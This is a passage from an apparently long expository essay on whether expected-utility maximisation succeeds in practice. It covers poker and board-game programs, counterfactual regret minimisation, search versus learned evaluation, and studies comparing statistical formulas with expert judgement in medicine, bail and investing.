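If the log probabilities rise and fall with utility, the first term is expected utility. The second term differs from the standard model because it rewards learning even when the agent will never use what it learns. When a repair costs 20, the factory's test cannot change the decision, so an expected-utility agent assigns it no value. An active-inference agent assigns it some value because the test still removes about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the fault.

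This extra curiosity wastes money in the factory, but it could help an agent that cannot plan far ahead, much as a reward for visiting new places helped the simulated bird find worms. Researchers have mostly tested active inference in models of the brain and on small simulated tasks, so there is little evidence of how it would compare with reinforcement learning on harder ones.

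## Games in which machines beat the best players

Games are the clearest examples of machines maximising an explicit quantity and beating the best people. The rules define winning, and the human opponents have practised for years. Researchers can also remove part of a program's calculation and measure how much worse it plays, which tests the link between maximising and winning more directly than a match does.

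### Why poker players must bluff

In poker, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. Suppose a pot holds one chip and Ann's card is equally likely to beat Bob's or lose to it. Ann knows which, but Bob does not. She may bet one chip, and Bob must then fold or call by adding one chip himself. If she does not bet, the player with the better card takes the pot.

If Ann bets only with winning cards, Bob folds whenever she bets, and she averages 0.5. If she bets every time, he always calls, so she gains 2 with a winning card, loses 1 with a losing card, and again averages 0.5. But if she bets all her winning cards and half her losing ones, Bayes' rule gives Bob a two-thirds probability that a bet means a winning card. He then does no better on average by calling than by folding, and Ann averages 0.75 whatever he does.

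If Bob calls half of her bets, the two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent if the players alternate seats.

A Bayesian agent, as in the rational agent model, would instead assign probabilities to Bob's possible ways of playing and choose the best reply. If Ann were sure that Bob calls half her bets, bluffing always, never or half the time would give her the same expected utility, so expected utility alone would not lead her to the right mixture. The famous poker programs average over the unknown cards, as a Bayesian agent would, but guard against the worst the opponent could do.

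### Learning from regret

Poker programs usually find their strategies by *counterfactual regret minimisation*. The program plays against itself and keeps a running total, called regret, for each action at each decision point. It repeats four steps:

1. Calculate what each available action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy.
2. Subtract what the program's own mixture of actions earned on average.
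3. Add the difference to that action's regret.
4. Next time, choose among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regrets.

Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors starts with equal probabilities and its opponent plays paper. Rock would have earned −1, paper 0 and scissors 1. The program's mixture averaged 0, so these numbers become the regrets. The program now plays only scissors. If the opponent then plays rock, the program earns −1, when rock would have earned 0 and paper 1. It adds 1 to rock's regret and 2 to paper's. The totals are 0 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors, so it next plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third.

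Each program's current mixture of actions may keep fluctuating, but when two such programs play each other, their average mixtures approach one third for each action. In any two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies approach an equilibrium. For poker, the program also weights each hand the opponent might hold by the probability that the opponent would reach that point in the game with that hand.

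In January 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced that they had nearly solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. A faster version of an existing algorithm ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers to produce the program Cepheus. A perfect opponent would win, on average, less than one thousandth of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand from Cepheus. Even after playing 12 hours a day for 70 years, that opponent would have a 1-in-20 chance of not being ahead.

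### Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit hold'em lets players choose the size of their bets, which raises the number of decision points to about 10¹⁶¹. Brown and Sandholm (2017), computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, describe how their program Libratus handles a game of this size.

Libratus first computes a rough strategy, called the blueprint, for a simplified game that treats similar hands and similar bets as the same. In the later betting rounds, it computes a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. If it solved that part of the game in isolation, an opponent could take advantage by playing differently earlier on, so it computes a strategy that leaves the opponent no better off than the blueprint would, whatever cards the opponent holds. Overnight, it also computes replies to the bet sizes that its opponents have used most and that the blueprint handles badly.

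In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize fund according to their results. Libratus won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of them individually. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives its final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. If the two sides were equally strong, a lead of this size would occur about once in 5,000 such matches.

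Brown and Sandholm also tested how much the calculation during play contributed. Using only its blueprint, Libratus lost to their previous program, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With the extra calculation, it won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. The game and the opponent were the same in both tests, so the comparison is good evidence that playing closer to optimally produced better results.

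Their next program, Pluribus, played the six-player game. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report that it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won over $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* puts this at about $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar. The standard error was 25 thousandths, even after a statistical method removed much of the luck, so this evidence is weaker than that for Libratus. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

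Computing power alone does not explain these wins. Calculating the blueprint for Pluribus would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices, and the program ran on two ordinary processors during play.

### Equilibrium play against fallible opponents

Parkes and Wellman observed in their article on *machina economicus* that equilibrium strategies in poker, although designed for perfectly rational opponents, did as well as any other strategy against fallible ones. This does not happen in every game, since in rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium player only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. In poker, however, people often play hands in ways that lose money against an equilibrium strategy, so the equilibrium player profits without having to identify their mistakes.

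Visitors to a public website played over 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. The Alberta researchers took the players with at least 500 hands, ranked them using some of their hands and measured their results on the rest. The weakest fifth lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the strongest fifth lost 87. Professionals often aim to win 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a weaker player.

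Equilibrium play does not win as much as possible from a flawed opponent. Some of Alberta's earlier programs had large weaknesses but lost to Cepheus only slowly, and an opponent designed to attack those weaknesses would have won far more. A Bayesian agent with an accurate model of its opponent could therefore win more than an equilibrium player. Brown and Sandholm did not attempt this because known methods need too many hands to learn an opponent's habits, and a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit someone can itself be exploited.

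In the Alberta comparisons, programs closer to the ideal did not always perform better. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessors had, even though a perfect opponent could have won more from it than from them.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so nobody needs to bluff. The games are hard because they have so many possible continuations. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

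*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training. On the paper's scale, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero's rating more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Taken literally, a 1,500-point gap would give the human player about one win in 5,600 games.

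AlphaZero applied the same design to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain, a neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then simulates many continuations. At each step, it follows the move with the highest score, which in the usual form of the rule is

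score = average value so far + c × move probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where c sets how much the search explores. Take c as 1 and suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 90 visits and an average value of 0.10, so it scores about 0.17. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 9 visits and an average value of 0.05, so it scores 0.25. The search tries B next, because it has examined B too little to dismiss it. When its time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

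After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty:

penalty = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p

Here z is the actual result, π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. A further small term keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The squared error is lowest on average when v equals the expected result, so v is an estimate of expected utility, with utilities set by the rules of the game. AlphaZero makes this estimate without ever computing a posterior by Bayes' rule. The second term trains the network to match its own search. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 60% of the visits, training raises the network's probability for that move, so the next search starts from a better network.

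In 100 games of chess at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then a champion program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It won 90 of 100 games of shogi against the champion program Elmo and lost 8. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000, so AlphaZero must have gained more from each position.

### How much strength comes from search

A program can win by comparing more of the consequences of its moves or by judging positions better. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) separated the two by testing the same chess networks with and without search. Its tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

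| Program | Plays the network's most probable move | Compares estimated values after each move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

These Elo ratings apply only within the tournament. Adding search to the value estimates raises AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440, enough to score about 93% against the same network without search. But Leela without search is rated within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network can make up for most of the loss of search. In match play, AlphaZero examined millions of positions per move rather than running 400 simulations, so the table probably understates how much search contributed to its victories.

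Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own 270-million-parameter network to play without search. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. During play, it maximised only by picking the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. But it had learned from 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. The network therefore held an imperfect copy of knowledge produced by search. In the tournament, it finished about 400 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it.

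Another Leela network, BT4, was trained on games played with search and can also play from its move probabilities alone. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes it as grandmaster level, but the study's own match was only five games against a player rated just over 2100. BT4 won all five.

The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. Stockfish now uses a neural network too, but a small, fast one that leaves time to examine more positions. Choosing between judging each position well and judging more positions is a practical case of bounded optimality. In chess, superhuman results come from combining learned knowledge with maximisation, and earlier maximisation produced much of that knowledge.

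### Hidden information without search

Search is harder when information is hidden, since the program must consider every position that might be the true one. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges an army and tries to capture the other's flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ possible states. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game by a form of self-play designed to approach an equilibrium, and it chose its moves without search (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). It reached the top three on the online platform Gravon. The former world champion Vincent de Boer wrote that he expected it to do very well at a world championship, which suggests a high standard of play but doesn't prove that it was superhuman.

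A more recent program has beaten the best people at Generals.io, an online game in which players expand across a map they can only partly see. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. Over two months, the program ranked first in all ten weekly standings for one-against-one play. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first result is decisive, but two equally skilled players would produce a margin at least as large as the second about one time in fifteen.

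Neither program computes a posterior over the opponent's hidden pieces as a separate step. Training may lead a network to make similar inferences, but these results did not require explicit Bayesian reasoning.

### What games supply

All these programs had the rules of the game, so they could simulate the consequences of a move without error. The rules give a planner the exact transition probabilities that the Bellman equation requires. A factory agent has to learn these probabilities from a limited number of breakdowns, so it may choose actions that look valuable only because its model is inaccurate.

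The utility is also given, since everyone agrees that checkmate is a win. The program's objective therefore matches the standard people use to judge it, so Russell's objection to fixed objectives doesn't apply to chess, though it does apply to most other tasks.

Self-play also needs huge numbers of attempts. The AlphaZero networks in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues had trained on 44 million games, and the Generals.io simulator runs at over 40 million frames a second on one graphics processor. A program that learned by treating patients or running companies could not make millions of mistakes before becoming skilled. Skill gained through self-play is also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's method works for several games, but a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

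Finally, a game limits what opponents can do, but not always enough to keep them from finding a program's weaknesses. A program with superhuman results against its usual opponents may therefore still play badly against others. Brown and Sandholm note that programs beat top players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but that the players learned to beat them after gaining more experience. They suggest this happened because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. In 2023, the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine repeatedly beat KataGo, a superhuman program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. He used a weakness that researchers had found with a program built to attack KataGo.

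### When the standard analysis earns less

The equilibrium guarantee applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate one difficulty with other games. Players choose places on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly, and players who each calculate a different one may end up side by side. Pluribus won at six-player poker without the guarantee, but that game is still zero-sum and gives players little chance to gain by cooperating.

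Another difficulty is commitment. Suppose one player proposes how to divide 100 and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A second player who always takes the better option will accept 1, so a proposer who knows this will offer only 1. A proposer who knows that the second player will refuse anything below 40 will offer 40. Refusing a low offer would cost the second player money, but being known to be willing to refuse earns that player 39 more.

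Committing to a strategy in advance brings no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game. The Alberta researchers let visitors to their website inspect Cepheus's whole strategy, since knowing an equilibrium strategy does not help an opponent beat it.

A defender of expected utility can reply that an agent choosing a policy before the offer would choose to refuse low offers. That is correct if the proposer can verify the policy, and it may be easier for a machine's builder to prove how the machine will behave than for a person to prove how they will. But when a low offer comes, the machine has to refuse it even though accepting has a higher expected utility. Commitment can also leave both players with nothing, as happens if the proposer has committed to offering at most 40 and the other player to refusing anything below 60.

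The *traveller's dilemma*, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994, raises a different problem. An airline has lost identical items belonging to two travellers and asks each to claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays each traveller that amount. Otherwise, it pays both the lower claim, plus 2 for the traveller who made it and minus 2 for the other.

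Two travellers who claim 100 get 100 each. But either could get 101 by claiming 99, and the other would then do better by claiming 98. The same reasoning continues down to 2, the only equilibrium, where each traveller gets 2. In experiments with real money, Monica Capra and colleagues found in 1999 that people claimed close to the maximum when the bonus and penalty were small, and towards the minimum when they were large. With a small bonus, two ordinary people earn far more than two players who follow the standard analysis.

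Claiming 2 is a mistake that comes from believing the other traveller will also reason down to 2, not from expected utility itself. A traveller who correctly believes that the other is equally likely to claim any whole number from 95 to 100 does best by claiming 96 or 97. Either claim has an expected payment of about 96.8, whereas a claim of 2 pays 4.

Self-play would encourage that mistake. Brown and Sandholm note that counterfactual regret minimisation, the method used to train the program that beat the poker professionals, eventually abandons any action that repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions would remove. In the traveller's dilemma, this leaves only the claim of 2, so two copies of a program trained this way would learn to collect 2 each. To earn 96.8 against a person, a program would need evidence of what people claim, which it cannot get by playing against itself.

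## Statistical rules compared with expert judgement

Professionals rely on experience to predict whether a patient has appendicitis or whether a released defendant will return to court. Unlike games, these questions have no written rules that settle the answer. For more than seventy years, researchers have compared professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas on the same cases. The formulas are more consistent than people, who often give different answers when given the same facts. These comparisons therefore test whether greater consistency improves performance on real work, although most of the formulas only add up a few weighted numbers.

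### From Meehl's review to 136 studies

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula or table. By his count, the clinicians were more accurate in only one. Grove and Meehl later reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that he had counted that study in the clinicians' favour by mistake.

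*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest review, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than professionals, and were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* puts the share that favoured the professionals at no more than 5%, so neither side had a clear advantage in roughly half the studies. The professionals did worse relative to the formulas when they could also draw on interviews.

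Researchers can compare formulas with experts only where someone has recorded the facts as numbers and the outcomes are known, conditions that suit formulas. Many of the formulas had also been fitted to the outcomes of earlier cases. Such a formula may outperform experts because it contains better information about which facts matter, rather than because it combines them more consistently.

### Diagnosis by Bayes' rule

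In the early 1970s F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds built a program that applied Bayes' rule to acute abdominal pain. They used the records of about 600 patients to count how often each symptom occurred with each common cause. The program started with the frequency of each cause and updated the cause's probability with each symptom. Suppose 30% of patients have appendicitis, and a symptom occurs in 75% of them and 25% of the others. The symptom raises the probability of appendicitis to 56%, and a second symptom with the same frequencies raises it to 79%. The second step assumes that the symptoms are independent once the cause is known, and if they always occur together, the correct figure is still 56%.

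Despite this crude assumption, the program correctly diagnosed 91.8% of 304 patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The doctors had examined the patients themselves, and the program used the findings they recorded.

A companion study of 472 patients helps to explain the margin. The program again got about 91% right when it used the frequencies counted from real patients. When it used doctors' own estimates of those frequencies, it got about 82% right, and the doctors alone got about 80%. Applying Bayes' rule to the doctors' beliefs therefore improved accuracy very little, and most of the program's advantage came from better data. Those data were local, and the program was less accurate in hospitals outside Leeds, where the patients differed and doctors may have recorded the same signs differently.

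David Heckerman's Pathfinder, developed in the 1980s, used Bayesian methods to distinguish more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. One leading pathologist supplied its probabilities. Heckerman and colleagues compared a version that treated the signs of disease as independent with a Bayesian network that allowed for connections between them. An expert rated the probabilities each version produced on 53 cases, giving the first version an average of about 8 out of 10 and the network about 9. This is evidence that allowing for the connections improved the program's answers. But because the ratings were an expert's opinion, the test could not show that the program was better than an expert.

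Doctors can badly misjudge probabilities. In a survey published in 2021 by Daniel Morgan and colleagues, 553 American clinicians estimated the chances of several illnesses before and after a test. For a woman with a positive mammogram, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 50%, but the evidence supported 3% to 9%. This is the same error the factory agent makes when it ignores the base rate.

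In 2023 Adam Rodman and colleagues gave the same cases to the language model GPT-4. Its estimates were closer to the correct answers than the clinicians' were before testing and after negative results, but not consistently closer after positive results. Peter Brodeur and colleagues reported in late 2024 that o1-preview, a later model trained to reason at length, was better than GPT-4 at listing possible diagnoses but no better at estimating these probabilities. Both models are now several generations old. The correct answers came from published research and expert review, so these comparisons do not measure how well the models or the clinicians would predict outcomes for real patients.

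### Bail and the missing outcomes

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied about 760,000 defendants in New York City. Judges there decided whom to release before trial. By law, they were to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a program on the defendants' ages, charges and criminal records. The judges also saw the defendants and heard the lawyers.

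In a simulation, using the program's ranking could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

The main difficulty is that when the program would release someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have missed a court date. The judge may have noticed something alarming that is not in the record, in which case the program's prediction for that person is too favourable.

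Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who saw similar defendants because the court assigned cases almost at random. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The program can pick 10 more defendants to jail, the ones it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so the researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. The program's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the strict judges' did.

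This check works only when the program jails more people than the lenient judges did. Estimates for releasing people whom every judge would jail still depend on assumptions about missing outcomes. Judges may also have cared about more than missed court dates, such as violent crime or a defendant's family, although the researchers found that the program could improve on several such measures at once. The program had learned from far more outcomes than any judge could remember, so part of its advantage, like that of the Leeds program, came from having more information.

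### A copy that outperforms the judge

A cleaner test of consistency would use a formula that contains no information the professional lacks. Goldberg (1970) built such formulas in *Man versus Model of Man*, using data that Meehl had collected. Each of 29 clinical psychologists had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

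Goldberg then measured how well the ratings and the formulas correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the person it copied. When he built each formula from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

A mechanic who judges machines by their vibration shows how this is possible. His usual policy is to put the chance of a fault at 20% for each level of vibration, which is 10 points too high at every level. His mood also moves each estimate up or down by 10 points.

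| Vibration level | True chance of a fault | Mechanic's estimate | Straight line fitted to his estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The fitted line recovers the mechanic's policy because the effects of his mood cancel out. Its average squared distance from the true chances is 0.01, compared with 0.02 for his own estimates. He is exactly right at levels 2 and 3, where his mood happens to cancel his bias, but the line does better overall because it avoids his large errors at levels 1 and 4. The line still has his bias of 10 points, which only a record of actual faults could correct.

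A real judge may also notice patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, and the copy loses these. Goldberg compares the two effects with a formula known as the lens model equation:

correlation of judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

correlation of copy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a second weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G measures how closely the two sums agree. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it is positive when the judge has useful knowledge that the second sum misses.

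For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The copy's correlation was therefore about 0.31. The linear part of the psychologist's own judgement contributed only 0.24, because the psychologist's ratings did not always follow the policy. The useful patterns that the copy left out contributed a little under 0.05. The copy gained about 0.07 by being consistent but lost most of that by leaving out those patterns, so its net gain was 0.03.

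A consistent judge can still have a low Rₛ. A psychologist might consistently follow a complicated rule that the copy leaves out, and if the rule is useless, the copy does better without it. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing bad ideas rather than random variation. However, Goldberg's average of all 29 psychologists' ratings suggests that the main problem was variation peculiar to each psychologist. Averaging cancels such variation but keeps any mistaken rule that all the psychologists share. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a copy of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33.

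The copies were also far from superhuman. The typical copy reached 0.31, below the best psychologist's 0.39. The best weighted sum fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, and a simple formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two reached 0.44. Knowing the actual diagnoses therefore improved accuracy several times as much as applying the psychologists' existing opinions consistently.

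### How far the result extends

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined results from 52 tasks that compared people's judgements with linear models of those judgements. The tasks included medical diagnosis, share prices and exam results. The models did better than the people in 42 tasks, and their correlation with the actual outcomes was higher by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices, who were mostly students, and 0.03 for experts, and the experts' margin of error included zero. In four weather-forecasting tasks, the models and the people did equally well. Correcting for measurement error raised the estimated overall gain to 0.23 in a smaller set of tasks, but this figure depends on how well the correction works.

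*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) found that replacing people with statistical copies of their own judgement helped more when the outcome was more predictable, when people were less consistent, when they had little experience or chance to learn, and when the experimenter supplied the facts as numbers. People who had to read the facts from the situation themselves did better relative to their copies, so tests that supply the facts as numbers may understate what experts can do at work.

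A weighted sum fitted to a person's judgements may be more accurate than the person, even when the correct rule is not a weighted sum. Goldberg describes an experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour under a rule that depended on combinations of the three. One person's judgements had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct answers, and a weighted sum fitted to those judgements had a correlation of 0.89.

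Whether a statistical model beats the expert it copies can also depend on how the researcher scales the data. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers judged 74% of the firms correctly, and the models that copied them judged 72% correctly. However, a few firms had extreme ratios, and after Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models did better than the officers they copied.

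Kleinberg and colleagues found the same effect in bail decisions. They trained another program to predict what judges would decide, and releasing defendants according to its predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. The judges' use of information they learned in court that was not in the record did more harm than good on average.

### Random weights

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, went further and tested formulas with almost no knowledge built in. They used the records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings in other ways and compared the scores from every method with supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' work. They drew 10,000 sets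 of random positive weights and applied each set to all the candidates. They also simulated a judge who uses new random weights for every candidate.

| How the seven ratings are combined | Company A | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall judgement | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
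| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Weights that best fit the outcomes | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The numbers are correlations with the supervisors' ratings. Neither random method uses any information about which qualities matter most, yet applying the same weights to everyone doubled the correlation. At Company B, all 10,000 fixed sets of weights correlated more strongly with the ratings than the psychologists' judgements did.

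These gains are much larger than Goldberg's, partly because the comparison is different. Goldberg tested each psychologist separately, so it did not matter if one was generally stricter than another. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to do this and pooled between 23 and 30 psychologists in each sample, so differences in strictness count as errors. The simulated judge has a similar handicap, because each new set of weights can have a different total, which raises or lowers a candidate's score on all seven qualities at once. The results are good evidence for using one standard for everyone, but weaker evidence about how erratic any single psychologist was.

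A fixed formula also misses exceptions. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week until he breaks his leg. Anyone who sees the plaster cast can predict that he will stay home, but a formula based on his past visits would miss this. Yu and Kuncel reply that such exceptions are rare by definition and that people often see them where there are none, so their mistakes in overruling a formula tend to outweigh the gains.

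### Equal weights

If random weights work, choosing the weights carefully may matter less than it appears. Dawes calls a weighted sum *improper* when its weights are not chosen to give the best fit. His main example uses three facts about graduate students in psychology: an entrance exam score, college grades and how selective the college was.

The formula must put such different numbers on a common scale before adding them. Suppose exam scores run from 500 to 800 and grades from 3.0 to 4.0. An applicant with an exam score of 750 and a grade of 3.3 is 83% of the way up the first scale and 30% of the way up the second, for a total of 1.13. Another with 680 and 3.7 is 60% and 70% of the way up, for a total of 1.30, so a formula with equal weights ranks the second applicant higher.

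Among 111 students at the University of Oregon, the equal-weight sum of the three facts correlated at 0.48 with teachers' later ratings. A sum with weights fitted to half the students and tested on the others correlated at 0.38. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19, but only 23 students had comparable ratings, so chance could easily have moved this figure by 0.2. As with bail, the outcomes for rejected applicants are missing.

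Fitted weights can lose to equal weights because of *estimation error*. Fitting finds the weights that work best on the available cases, so the weights partly reflect chance patterns that do not recur in new cases. This effect is large when there are few cases. Equal weights are usually somewhat wrong, but chance patterns cannot make them worse. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per fact before they do better than equal weights on new cases. Goldberg's 11 questionnaire scores would need 165 to 220 patients by this estimate, well below the 861 he had.

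Even with equal weights, someone has to choose the facts and decide whether each should raise or lower the score. Dawes thinks experts are good at this but bad at combining the facts. In one of his examples, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each sample and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors recorded did.

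### Dividing money equally

Investment is a sharper test because finance has a standard theory of how to maximise expected utility. Under this theory, an investor estimates each asset's average return and risk, and how the assets move together, then calculates the best mixture. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared 14 versions of this method with dividing the money equally. They used seven sets of monthly returns and tested each method on months it had not used for its estimates. None of the 14 consistently earned a higher return for the risk taken than equal division did.

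Suppose two assets both return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and move independently. The best mixture is half of each, which keeps the average return at 8% and lowers the standard deviation to about 14 points. An investor who doesn't know the true averages might estimate them from the last ten years of returns. In half of all ten-year periods, the two estimates will differ by more than 6 points purely by luck. An investor who treats the estimates as correct will put more money into the luckier asset and expect a higher return, but will get the same 8% on average with more risk. The optimizer's curse therefore also affects how much of each asset an investor buys.

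With more assets, there are more quantities to estimate. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated, using figures typical of the American stock market, that the basic method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat dividing money equally among 25 assets. Investors commonly use five or ten years of data.

Some of the 14 methods used Bayesian corrections that pull the estimates towards a common value, and these did not reliably solve the problem either. But the result does not count against an ideal Bayesian agent, which would also divide its money almost equally if it had little reason to think one asset better than another and a prior that reflected this. The methods that did badly relied too heavily on weak evidence. Mark Kritzman and colleagues argued in 2010 that this made the comparison unfair to optimisation, because no sensible investor would estimate expected returns from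 a few recent years. They found that optimised portfolios usually did better than equal division when the expected returns came from longer records or simple, plausible assumptions.

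## Studies of whether more rational people get better results

A formula that copies a judge is more consistent than the judge on one narrow task. People also differ in how consistent they are across many kinds of decisions, which gives another way to test the 2012 claim. If greater rationality leads to better results, people who come closer to the rational agent model should get into less trouble, save more and forecast better.

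### Decision-making competence and life events

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, combined people's results on a set of laboratory tasks into a single score for how well each person makes decisions. Some tasks test consistency, such as whether a person's answer changes when a problem is reworded or whether their estimates of related risks are compatible. Others use an outside standard, such as whether people's confidence in their answers matches how often they are right. The score therefore reflects calibration and some knowledge of the world as well as coherence.

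The researchers gave the tasks to 360 people from the Pittsburgh area, aged 18 to 88, and asked which of 41 bad outcomes each had experienced, mostly over the previous ten years. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015) later compared the outcomes one by one in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*. For most outcomes, they counted only people who could have experienced them. For missed flights, for example, they counted only people who had flown.

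| Outcome | Less competent half | More competent half |
|---|---|---|
| Evicted before a lease ran out | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Electricity, gas, water or cable cut off for late payment | 27.9% | 4.6% |
| Missed a flight | 14.7% | 7.3% |
| Declared bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| Locked keys in the car | 56.1% | 52.5% |
| Owed more than $5,000 on credit cards | 30.1% | 43.6% |
| Average over all 41 outcomes | 32.3% | 24.8% |

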